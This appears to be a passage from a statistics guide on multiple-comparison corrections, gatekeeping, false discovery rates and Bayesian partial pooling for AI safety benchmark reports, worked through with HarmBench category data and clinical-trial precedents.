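1. Run the F-test on all $k$ groups and stop if it is not significant.
2. Compare every pair as in Tukey's method, but with $q_{k-1,\nu}$ in place of $q_{k,\nu}$.

The Hayter-Fisher method does need the F-test as a gate. If all $k$ groups are equal, the F-test holds the error rate at 5%. If they are not, at most $k-1$ of them can be equal, so Tukey's cut-off for $k-1$ groups is enough. According to CBU statistics Wiki's *More on the Hayter-Fisher multiple comparison test*, the method has slightly more power than Tukey's. The gain shrinks as groups are added. In large samples with four groups, a pair must differ by 2.34 standard errors, compared with 2.57 for Tukey's method. With ten groups, the cut-offs are 3.10 and 3.16. Fisher's uncorrected cut-off is 1.96 in both cases.

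Tukey's standard method assumes separate samples, while models in a benchmark usually answer the same prompts. The Romano-Wolf method estimates the resulting correlations from the data:

1. Calculate a test statistic for every pair of models.
2. Draw a random sample of prompts with replacement, keeping all the models' scores on a prompt together. Recalculate the statistics, centred so that the null hypothesis holds, and record the largest.
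3. Repeat this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the cut-off.
4. Declare every pair above the cut-off different, remove those pairs, and find a new cut-off from the rest.
5. Stop when no further pair passes.

If all the comparisons are strongly correlated, the largest test statistic is seldom much above the others, so the Romano-Wolf cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's. Romano-Wolf also doesn't require an omnibus test first.

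### What a gate adds to a correction

Many researchers apply Bonferroni or Tukey only after an omnibus test is significant. GraphPad's *Relationship between overall ANOVA and multiple comparisons tests*, from a statistics program's manual, advises against this. It cites a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney, who argue that such methods are substitutes for the omnibus test. Requiring a significant omnibus result as well pushes the error rate below the intended 5% and "inappropriately decreases power". GraphPad lists two exceptions, Fisher's procedure and Scheffé's test. Scheffé's test covers every possible contrast between groups, such as the average of two models against the average of three others. It can find a significant contrast only if the omnibus F-test is significant, so requiring a significant F-test first doesn't change its results.

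Goeman and Solari measured how often an unnecessarily strict procedure misses differences that a less strict one finds. Their example has three groups of six subjects, with a variance of 1 and true means of 1, 0 and −1. They compared the usual F-test followed by Tukey with a step-down version of Tukey, which skips the F-test and, once any pair is significant, retests the remaining pairs at the unadjusted 5% level. The step-down version finds more differences than the F-test followed by Tukey in 26% of experiments, and more than the F-test followed by Bonferroni in 31%.

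The loss in these figures comes from correcting the pairs as if there had been no gate. With three groups, the gate itself causes almost no loss. Goeman and Solari also tried Fisher's procedure, which keeps the F-test but leaves the pairs uncorrected, and it gave exactly the same findings as step-down Tukey 97.4% of the time.

Their worked example is a trial comparing a placebo and two doses of a medicine, with 20 patients in each group. The F-test gives p < 0.001, and the uncorrected p-values are below 0.001 for placebo against the high dose, 0.027 for placebo against the low dose and 0.037 between the doses. Because there are only three groups and the F-test is significant, all three differences count as significant without further correction. Applying an ordinary Tukey correction after the F-test raises the last two p-values to 0.068 and 0.092, so only the difference between placebo and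 the high dose remains significant.

Evaluators can also use an omnibus test as a gate with more groups, as long as they conclude from a significant result only that at least one difference is real. For all pairs of four models, this reduces the maximum number of true null hypotheses from six to three, so Shaffer's method can start at 0.05/3. For two models compared in 44 separate categories, it reduces the maximum only from 44 to 43, so Holm's method can start at 0.00116 instead of 0.00114. This improvement is tiny, and the gate means that the evaluator cannot report any differences when the omnibus test is not significant.

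If three models are compared in several categories, each category can have its own three-group omnibus test as a gate, but the categories must share the 5% error rate. An equal split over HarmBench's six categories would give each a threshold of 0.0083. In the miscellaneous category, where the version with no safety principles had all five violations, the omnibus p-value is about 0.009, which is above that threshold. The two differences that were significant when that category was tested alone would therefore no longer be significant.

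### Follow-up tests in a chi-squared table

An evaluator who finds that one model's violation rate varies by category will want to know which categories stand out. The usual tool is the adjusted residual. For a cell with observed count $O$, expected count $E$, row total $R$ and column total $C$ in a table of $N$ responses, it is

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - R/N)(1 - C/N)}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, $r$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Its square is the chi-squared statistic for that category against all the others combined. Many guides treat any residual beyond ±1.96 as significant, but a table with six categories gives six chances of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the cut-off to ±2.64.

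For VA, the residuals are 8.0 for misinformation, −3.3 for illegal activities and −2.5 for chemical and biological weapons. The −2.5 is beyond the usual cut-off but not the corrected one. The remaining residuals are −2.0 for the miscellaneous category, −1.5 for harassment and −0.2 for cybercrime.

The residual for illegal activities is mostly a side effect of misinformation, so it is not good evidence that VA is unusually safe there. Misinformation accounts for 29 of VA's 42 violations and raises the average used to judge every other category. Without it, VA's overall rate falls from 14% to 5.5%, and the residual for illegal activities shrinks to −1.7.

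Pairwise tests avoid this problem by comparing two categories directly. The analyst runs a chi-squared or exact test on two rows of the table and repeats this for every pair. Six categories make 15 pairs, so Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0033. Shaffer's method is a better choice because the categories are now the groups being compared. Residuals need fewer tests and suit finding which categories depart from the overall pattern, but only a pairwise test can show whether cybercrime is worse than illegal activities.

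### A shortcut for closed testing

Closed testing makes the omnibus test a valid gatekeeper by repeating it on every combination of categories. This is practical even for 44 categories because most of the tests are redundant.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether closed testing with the summed chi-squared statistic would declare cybercrime significant. Among all the combinations of four categories that include cybercrime, the one with the smallest sum is the hardest to reject. If that one passes, so do all the others of the same size. The evaluator therefore needs only one test for each size:

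1. Start with cybercrime alone.
2. Add the category with the smallest statistic among the rest, and compare the sum with the critical value for two degrees of freedom.
3. Keep adding the next smallest category and testing the new sum until all the categories are in.
4. Declare cybercrime significant if every one of these tests is.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence*, write the shortcut as a formula for the adjusted p-value. If $S$ is the category or set of interest and $J_i$ holds the $i$ largest p-values outside it, then

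$$\bar{p}(S) = \max_{i}\; p(S \cup J_i)$$

*Too Many, Too Improbable* (Mogensen and Markussen, 2021) proves that a similar shortcut works for a wide class of tests. The main conditions are that a smaller p-value never weakens the combined evidence and that the null distribution depends only on the number of categories combined. Checking one category out of $K$ takes at most $K$ tests, and checking all of them takes at most $K(K-1)/2$, which is 946 for 44 categories.

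The table shows the shortcut applied to cybercrime in the HarmBench comparison. The miscellaneous category, where neither version had a violation, can be omitted or included with a statistic of zero.

| Categories in the combination | Smallest sum, empty category left out | Smallest sum, empty category counted | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 5.99 |
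| 3 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 10.07 | 9.05 | 9.49 |
| 5 | 14.86 | 10.07 | 11.07 |
| 6 | – | 14.86 | 12.59 |

Cybercrime passes at every size only if the empty category is left out. If that category counts as a degree of freedom, the four-category sum of 9.05 falls short of the critical value of 9.49, and the five-category sum fails too. Leaving it out is correct, but it is uncomfortable that a category with no information can decide the result. The choice matters little under Holm's method, where dropping the category lowers the adjusted p-value from 0.016 to 0.013.

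A permutation test removes the ambiguity because an empty category adds zero to both the real sum and every shuffled sum. Adding up the probabilities of the possible splits gives cybercrime an adjusted p-value of about 0.02 with or without the empty category. *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (2021) provides a shortcut for closed testing with permutation cut-offs, so the method remains practical for larger benchmarks.

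Tian and colleagues measure how much these guarantees raise a p-value by dividing the adjusted p-value by the original one. For cybercrime, with the empty category excluded, the ratio is about 15 with the summed chi-squared test (0.039 against 0.0026) and 5 with Holm's method. Holm's method is also a closed test, using Bonferroni for every combination, so the ratios differ only because of the test used on each combination.

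Each test suits a different pattern of differences, so Mogensen and Markussen suggest mixing them. For example, an analyst could test small combinations with the smallest p-value and large ones with a test that accumulates evidence. This is valid if the analyst fixes the plan before seeing the data.

### p-values that allow for the gate

Holm's method and closed testing limit the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons that evaluators run. If evaluators publish only the comparisons that pass the gate, a reader might want a guarantee about those comparisons instead. When a report covers only one category, for example, the gate and the follow-up are the same test. If the models are equally safe, that test is significant 5% of the time, as intended, but every published result is a false positive.

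Heller, Meir and Chatterjee (2017), in *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests*, developed p-values for this situation. Their examples come from genetics, where researchers first test a whole gene and then look for the variants responsible. The idea is to ask how surprising a result is among the data sets that would have opened the gate. For independent categories and a summed chi-squared gate with critical value $c$, the calculation is short:

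1. Add up the statistics of all the other categories.
2. Subtract this from $c$. The remainder is how much category $j$ had to contribute for the gate to open.
3. Find the probability that a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom reaches the remainder.
4. Divide the ordinary p-value by that probability.

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j}{P\left(\chi^2_1 \ge c - \sum_{k \ne j}\chi^2_k\right)}$$

If the other categories alone are enough to make the omnibus test significant, the remainder is zero or negative, so the probability is 1 and the p-value does not change.

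For HarmBench's five non-empty categories, $c$ is 11.07. The categories other than cybercrime sum to 5.82, so cybercrime had to contribute at least 5.25 to reach $c$. A contribution that large occurs by chance 2.2% of the time, so the conditional p-value is 0.0026 / 0.022 = 0.12. For illegal activities, the conditional p-value is 0.029 / 0.32 = 0.09. Neither p-value is significant, even before correcting for testing five categories.

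The omnibus test was significant only because of cybercrime, so passing it used up most of that category's evidence. The conditional result therefore seems strict, since cybercrime passed every correction above at the level of a single comparison between VA and SA. Heller and colleagues knew that their method has low power when a single category differs, and they offer a hybrid. The hybrid p-value is twice the smaller of the conditional p-value and a second one calculated as if no category differed. The second p-value is about 0.048 for cybercrime, so the hybrid gives about 0.10.

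*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) solves the same problem for F-tests, which suit graded scores. It shows that Heller and colleagues' method, which assumes known variances, does not control the error rate in that setting. Readers can compute the paper's corrected p-values from the standard output of a published regression, without the raw data, which is useful when they suspect that a study would not have been published without a significant F-test.

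McGough and colleagues say that corrections such as Bonferroni do not solve this problem, but that it disappears if researchers report the follow-up tests regardless of the omnibus result. This is a much easier solution for a safety evaluator. Publishing all the categories with Holm-adjusted p-values loses less power than conditioning on an unnecessary omnibus test.

### Gatekeeping in clinical trials

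Medical statisticians use the word "gatekeeping" for a stricter procedure than an omnibus gate. Burnett and Jaki (2024) describe the simplest form in *Making all pairwise comparisons in multi-arm clinical trials without control treatment*. Researchers put their hypotheses in order before the trial begins, test the first at the full 5% level, and test each later one only if the one before it was significant.

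Testing the hypotheses in a fixed order and stopping at the first one not rejected gives strong control of the error rate. Researchers can get a false positive only if they reject the first true null hypothesis in the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each rejection allows only one more test, whereas rejecting the omnibus hypothesis allows tests of every category at once.

Researchers running trials with many outcomes often group their tests into families and test the families in order, for example main outcomes first and secondary outcomes second. In the most common version, they test the secondary family only if every main outcome is significant, and they correct for multiple testing within each family, using a method such as Holm's. The secondary tests always need this correction, even after the main family passes, but people who borrow the term "gatekeeper" for safety reports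 tend to omit it.

The result depends heavily on the order of testing. Using Pearson's test, an evaluator who had listed cybercrime first and illegal activities second could report both differences between VA and SA, since the p-values of 0.0026 and 0.029 are each below 0.05. An evaluator who started with chemical and biological weapons, arguably the gravest category, would have found two violations on each side and stopped with nothing to report. Burnett and Jaki see little reason to use the method unless the order has a scientific basis, as with increasing doses of one drug. Harm categories seldom have such a basis. Reserving a share of the 5% for each grave category is safer, because a null result in one category does not block the remaining tests.

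### Simulations on small AI evaluations

Arawjo tested eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons on simulated AI evaluations in which 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts answer the same items. The study measured how often each method produced a false positive when nothing differed, and how often it correctly separated the best model from every other. These are the averages for two of the three kinds of score in the study, over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000:

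| Method | False positives, pass-or-fail | Best model found, pass-or-fail | False positives, continuous | Best model found, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% |

The first four methods differ little. Switching from Bonferroni to the best of them raises the chance of identifying the best model by about two percentage points. Friedman-Nemenyi, a rank-based method that machine learning researchers long used to compare algorithms, does much worse on pass-or-fail scores, presumably because most of the ranks are tied.

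Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. On real benchmark data with ten items, Romano-Wolf had a false positive rate of 7.8%. Arawjo also prefers Shaffer's method whenever any model has fewer than five results with the rarer outcome, which will be the case in many safety reports. In four of HarmBench's six categories, for example, at least one of VA and SA had fewer than five violations.

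The false positive rates come from simulations with no real differences, so they measure only weak control. Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical rates because they share the same first threshold, and under the global null the first rejection is already an error. Even the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the false discovery rate and not the family-wise error rate, has a rate of 2.5%. An ordinary omnibus gate with uncorrected follow-ups would also have passed this check. The case for Holm and Shaffer rests on their proofs, and the simulations are more useful for showing where the resampling methods fail.

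### Which procedure suits which design

Holm's method is a good default for the most common safety comparison, which involves two models and a dozen or more categories. The other procedures are worth the extra work in particular designs.

| Design | Suitable procedure | Omnibus gate |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, separate categories | Holm | Not needed |
| Two models, many small differences expected | Closed testing with a summed statistic | Built in, repeated on every combination |
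| Three models in one category | Omnibus test, then uncorrected pairs | Required |
| Four or more models, graded scores, separate prompts | Tukey | Not needed |
| The same, with an F-test already planned | Hayter-Fisher | Required |
| Several models, same prompts, at least 30 items | Romano-Wolf | Not needed |
| Several models, under 30 items or very few violations | Shaffer | Not needed |
| One model, which categories stand out | Adjusted residuals with Bonferroni or Holm | Not needed |
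| Hypotheses with a natural order | Fixed order, each at 5% | Each test is the gate for the next |
| Only comparisons that pass a gate get published | Conditional p-values, then Holm | Required |

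## Accepting some false findings, pooling estimates, or not correcting at all

Holm's method and the other procedures above limit the chance of even one false finding. That is a strict standard for a report whose readers only need to know where to look next. An evaluator can instead accept a small share of false findings, or estimate all the categories together so that noisy results move towards the average. Some statisticians argue against correcting at all.

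### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the findings declared, counting the share as zero when there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced it in 1995, with a simple way to control it. For $K$ categories and a rate of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the $i$-th smallest a threshold of $0.05 \times i/K$.
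3. Find the highest-ranked p-value that is at or below its own threshold.
4. Declare that category significant, along with every category that has a smaller p-value.

Here are the steps applied to 12 invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below its threshold? | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | No | Yes |
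| 4 | 0.016 | 0.0167 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0208 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0250 | No | No |
| 7 to 12 | 0.12, 0.23, 0.35, 0.52, 0.71, 0.90 | 0.0292 to 0.05 | No | No |

The third category misses its own threshold but is still significant because the fourth meets its threshold. Six categories would be significant without a correction, and only two with Holm's method.

If no category differs, every finding is false, so the share of false findings is 100% whenever there are any findings. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate, so the method also controls the family-wise error rate in this case, which is called weak control. When some differences are real, the two rates can differ. Suppose that 30 of 40 categories differ by so much that their p-values are practically zero. The false discovery rate is only 1.25%, but the chance of at least one false finding among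 the other ten is about 33%, because the 30 obvious findings raise the p-value threshold for the rest.

Whether that matters depends on how the findings are used. If each flagged category gets another few hundred prompts or a manual review, one false lead in 20 does little harm. If a flagged category goes into a press release or blocks a launch, readers will treat it as a finding in its own right, and an error rate averaged over all findings does little to assure them that this one is true. In *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) similarly consider the family-wise rate most appropriate where a single false positive could compromise the conclusions as a whole.

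The method also works better with many findings than with few. If a report has two findings, the share that are false can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the 5% describes only the average over many such reports. In the HarmBench comparison of VA with SA, the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a 5% rate finds a significant difference only in cybercrime, as Holm's method does. At 10%, it would also find one in illegal activities.

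Dependence between the tests can be a problem. Carragher's software package documentation, *Methods for Detecting Safety Signals in Clinical Trials Using Body-Systems*, notes that the proofs cover independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. These conditions include comparing two models category by category, but not necessarily comparing all pairs among several models.

### The precedent of side effects in drug trials

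Drug trials have had the same problem for decades. A trial tests one or two main outcomes but also records every adverse event, meaning any medical problem that occurs during the trial, whatever its cause. There can be several hundred kinds of adverse event, which researchers usually group by body system, such as the digestive system or the skin.

The standard example is a vaccine trial with 296 healthy children aged 12 to 18 months, described in *Approximate posterior inference for multiple testing* (Murua and Nembot-Simo, 2018). One group received a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The control group received the first three together and the chickenpox vaccine 42 days later. To isolate the effect of adding the chickenpox component, researchers compared the first group's initial 42 days with the control group's days 42 to 84. They counted 40 kinds of adverse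 event in eight body systems, and four of them had p-values below 0.05.

In 2004, Mehrotra and Heyse, of the drug company Merck, used these data to illustrate a two-level method called Double FDR:

1. Take the smallest p-value in each body system to represent that system.
2. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment to the eight representatives.
3. Apply it again to the individual events within each system.
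4. Flag an event if its own adjusted p-value and its system's are both below their thresholds.

With both thresholds at 5%, the rule flags only irritability, which has adjusted p-values of 0.02 across systems and 0.0075 within its own. An ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment over all 40 events gives irritability an adjusted p-value of 0.10 and flags nothing. Murua and Nembot-Simo write that diarrhoea also remained significant after the adjustment, but the published p-values give it an adjusted value of about 0.20 within the digestive system, which is above the threshold.

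Thresholds of 5% do not guarantee a false discovery rate of 5% here. The smallest of eleven p-values is more likely to be low by chance than the smallest of three, and the rule does not allow for that when it compares systems. According to JMP, a statistics program that offers the method, the 2004 version relied on simulations to control the rate, and a later version avoids them by adjusting the p-values three times, first within each system, then across systems, and finally among all the events in the systems that passed. Irritability has an adjusted p-value of 0.06 at the second stage.

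Grouping helps mainly when a weak signal shares a group with a strong one. AIR-Bench has 314 fine categories in 45 groups, or about seven per group. If two categories in the same group have p-values of 0.0001 and 0.01 and nothing else stands out, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg declares only the first significant, while the three-stage version declares both significant. The three-stage version offers no gain for a single isolated signal when the groups are equal in size.

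Berry and Berry analysed the same trial in 2004 with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior distribution for the unknown effects and updates it with the data. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the log odds ratio between the two groups for event $j$ in body system $i$. Then

$$\theta_{ij} = 0 \text{ with probability } \pi_i, \qquad \text{otherwise } \theta_{ij} \sim N(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Each body system has its own $\pi_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, and the model links the systems by drawing these from shared distributions. Grieve's *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance* gives results for this model and for a simpler one that does not allow effects of exactly zero. The last two columns show the probability that the combined vaccine made the event more common.

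| Event | Combined vaccine (of 148) | Control (of 132) | p-value | Zero allowed | Zero not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 98% | 99.9% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 58% | 99.7% |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 52% | 98.7% |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 44% | 95.6% |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 33% | 97.6% |
| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 34% | 86% |
| Eczema | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4% | 84% |

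Crying and eczema have identical counts, but crying gets a probability of 34% because it belongs to the same body system as irritability. Eczema is a skin problem, and the evidence across skin problems is inconsistent. The last column shows how much the prior matters. When the prior rules out a zero effect, an effect on rash looks almost certain, and even two cases of eczema against none look suspicious.

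The trial maps closely onto safety benchmarks. The two models correspond to the trial groups, fine harm categories to adverse events, and broad categories to body systems. Harm categories are simpler in one respect, because each prompt normally belongs to only one, whereas a child can have both a fever and a rash, which makes adverse events correlated.

The groups are harder to justify. These methods assume that a real effect is likely to affect several events in the same body system, and there are often biological reasons for this. But two harms listed together in one of the policies behind AIR-Bench don't necessarily depend on the same part of a model's safety training. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues warn that results are sensitive to the grouping and that researchers should settle on the groups before the analysis.

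They found 18 methods of this kind, 11 of them Bayesian, but little evidence that anyone uses them in practice and no basis yet for recommending one. Some of the methods leave out rare events. *Assessing safety at the end of clinical trials using system organ* (2021) found that doing so raises the power of the error-controlling procedures but also changes the error rates of all the methods, so rare events should not be left out automatically.

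Regulators have not settled whether to correct for multiple tests either. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* contrasts international guidance that adjustment is useful for safety data with European guidance that it is counterproductive when tests serve only to flag possible problems. Trial statisticians often sort events into three tiers: those with a hypothesis stated in advance, those they collect routinely, and rare serious events that experts examine one by one. The grouped methods are mainly for the routine tier, so evaluators who use them in a safety report would still test the gravest categories separately.

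### How partial pooling works

Berry and Berry's model is a form of partial pooling, which estimates all categories in one model and pulls noisy estimates towards the average. It is a compromise between giving every category the same estimate and estimating each category separately.

In the simplest version, category $j$ has a true gap $\theta_j$ between two models and an observed gap $y_j$ with standard error $\sigma_j$. The true gaps vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$:

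$$y_j \sim N(\theta_j, \sigma_j^2), \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the category's own result and the overall mean:

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\, y_j + (1 - w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

Its standard deviation is $\sigma_j\sqrt{w_j}$. A category with few prompts has a large $\sigma_j$, so its weight is small and pooling changes its estimate a lot.

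Suppose a new model version is worse than the old one by 2 percentage points on average, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. In one category with 25 prompts, the old version has 1 violation and the new one 6, a gap of 20 points. The standard error is 9.4 points, so the weight is 25 / (25 + 88.3) = 0.22, and the estimate is 0.22 × 20 + 0.78 × 2 = 6 points. The same violation rates on more prompts would shrink much less:

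| Prompts per version | Raw gap | Weight on the category's own data | Pooled gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 0.22 | 6.0 points | −2.7 to 14.6 |
| 250 | 20 points | 0.74 | 15.3 points | 10.3 to 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 0.92 | 18.5 points | 15.7 to 21.3 |

The analyst has to estimate $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the data, which is difficult with few categories. When violations are rare, pooling log odds is better than pooling percentage points, because the normal approximation is poor for rates near zero.

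Estimates that shrink in this way are biased, but they vary less. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to AI performance across groups defined by race, gender and age. In its medical data, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. The method's estimates were considerably more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for the small groups. This result concerns accuracy over the groups as a whole, so the estimate for a group that really is unusual could still be worse.

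Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling makes most corrections unnecessary. When two categories have the same standard error $\sigma$, pooling multiplies the z-score for the difference between them by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}}$$

With the 25-prompt figures above, this factor is 0.47, so two categories would have to differ by 4.2 standard errors before pooling to reach 1.96 afterwards. A Bonferroni correction for all 66 pairs of 12 categories requires less, at 3.4. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 5, the difference required before pooling would fall to 2.2. The pooling threshold is higher when the categories appear similar and lower when they clearly differ, while the Bonferroni threshold depends only on the number of tests.

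Gelman and colleagues checked this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. When the true effects varied little between schools, separate estimates gave at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. Pooled estimates gave at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of those differences had the right sign. But pooling also detected fewer differences when the true effects were larger, with 3% of comparisons significant, compared with 12% for separate estimates.

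### Pooling in AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adapted these models for AI evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It nests responses within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains, and estimates all levels together.

HiBayES includes an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES instead estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. A plain average in a safety report would likewise give more weight to categories with more questions.

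Luettgau and colleagues state that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model. Their examples are a weak test of that claim. When they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, pooling led to much the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests, which is expected with 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark. Harm categories often have 10 to 70 prompts, and at that size the prior can dominate the estimates. HiBayES's example prior puts the standard deviation between domains at around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to only 0.2 percentage points near a violation rate of 2%. Thousands of questions outweighed this prior in the coding and reasoning example, but 25 prompts might not.

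Another of their rules is risky for safety work. It treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. If two models each had one violation in ten prompts, both intervals would run from about 2% to 41% with a uniform prior. The models would count as equivalent even though one could easily be several times as dangerous as the other.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a related method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks, using both simple averages and a mixed model, which treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. For accuracy on all similar questions, the two methods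 gave similar estimates, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. This extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data.

AI 800-3 mainly pools across questions, not harm categories, but the distinction still applies. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's 25 self-harm prompts without good evidence that they differ on self-harm requests in general. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On one, the models answered each question fairly consistently but varied more between questions, and on the other it was the reverse. A 10% violation rate could mean that a tenth of the prompts always produce a violation or that every prompt produces one a tenth of the time, and these problems need different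 fixes.

An example closer to safety is a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants access to language models and 76 only the internet. Four participants with language models and five without completed the three core tasks, so the ratio of the first group's completion rate to the second's was 0.79. After the trial, the researchers pooled results across five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling raised the estimate above 1 because participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Neither ratio is strong evidence of an effect, and the researchers show the raw and pooled results side by side.

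### When shrinkage hides an exceptional category

Partial pooling works worst when only one category truly differs. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues note that a lone signal in a group will "lose strength". In the earlier example of 40 categories with 100 prompts per version, one category rises from 2% to 20% and the rest stay the same. If the model estimates the mean and spread of the true gaps correctly, it shrinks the 18-point rise to 5.8 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 10.4. An evaluator would still detect the rise but would badly underestimate its size.

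One remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional extreme category. Suppose 95% of the true gaps come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point and 5% from one with a standard deviation of 15 points, both centred on zero. The 18-point rise then shrinks only to about 16 points, while a 3-point gap between two low rates still shrinks to less than 1 point.

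Heavier tails cannot make up for a lack of data, though. With the same prior, the 20-point gap on 25 prompts shrinks to about 2 points, because chance is still the more likely explanation. An evaluator who worries about that category needs more prompts.

Another remedy is to let the spread differ between groups, as Berry and Berry's model does with a separate $\sigma_i$ for each body system. If the categories under cybercrime vary widely and those under hate hardly at all, a single $\tau$ shrinks the cybercrime results too much and the hate results too little. But a group of three categories contains very little information about its own spread, so the estimate of that spread depends heavily on the prior.

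Bayesian methods also allow a different threshold for each category. Some of the side-effect methods penalize missing a severe event more than raising a false alarm about it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a later tool from the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar safeguard for rare events. It stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, but if the measured success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before checking precision. A model that rarely gives dangerous help therefore gets more attempts before testing ends.

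### The case against correcting

In 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons at all. Researchers who adjust assume that chance is the default explanation for whatever they observe, and they avoid some false leads but miss some real ones. Adjustment also makes the evidence for one finding depend on what else the researchers looked at. For instance, the cybercrime difference between VA and SA passes or fails a correction depending on how many comparisons are in the family, even though the models' answers are the same.

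Gelman and colleagues object to the null hypothesis itself because they doubt that two groups are ever exactly equal. They worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. Like the doubts about the global null, this objection is more persuasive for models from different developers than for two versions of one model that should behave alike.

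Even Gelman and colleagues accept a correction in some cases. Their example is the claim that attractive parents have more daughters, based on a survey in which 52% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 44% for the other parents (p = 0.015). They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made with the same survey. Real differences in sex ratios are usually below one percentage point, so the null hypothesis is nearly true, and a Bonferroni correction would rightly have made the result non-significant.

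They also admit that their alternative takes effort when the outcomes differ greatly in kind. Simple partial pooling assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning nothing known in advance suggests that one gap should be larger than another. That assumption is doubtful for a list that runs from defamation to biological weapons, especially if a developer has worked on only some of the categories.

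### Describing every category or singling some out

The best reply to Rothman is that selecting the worst category for a headline nearly always means selecting from the results most distorted by chance. Suppose that two identical models each answer 100 prompts in each of 44 categories, with a true violation rate of 10% everywhere. The largest observed gap will typically be about 10 percentage points. On average, 95% of the 44 confidence intervals will still contain the true gap of zero. But the interval around the largest gap contains zero only if all the others do too, which happens about 10% of the time.

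A report that gives an estimate and an interval for every category, without highlighting any, can therefore reasonably leave the intervals uncorrected. It should state that about two of its 44 intervals will miss the true value. Arawjo takes a similar approach in evalstats, a software package for AI evaluation that emphasizes intervals and effect sizes over p-values. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude the ten-prompt categories in SORRY-Bench's base set.

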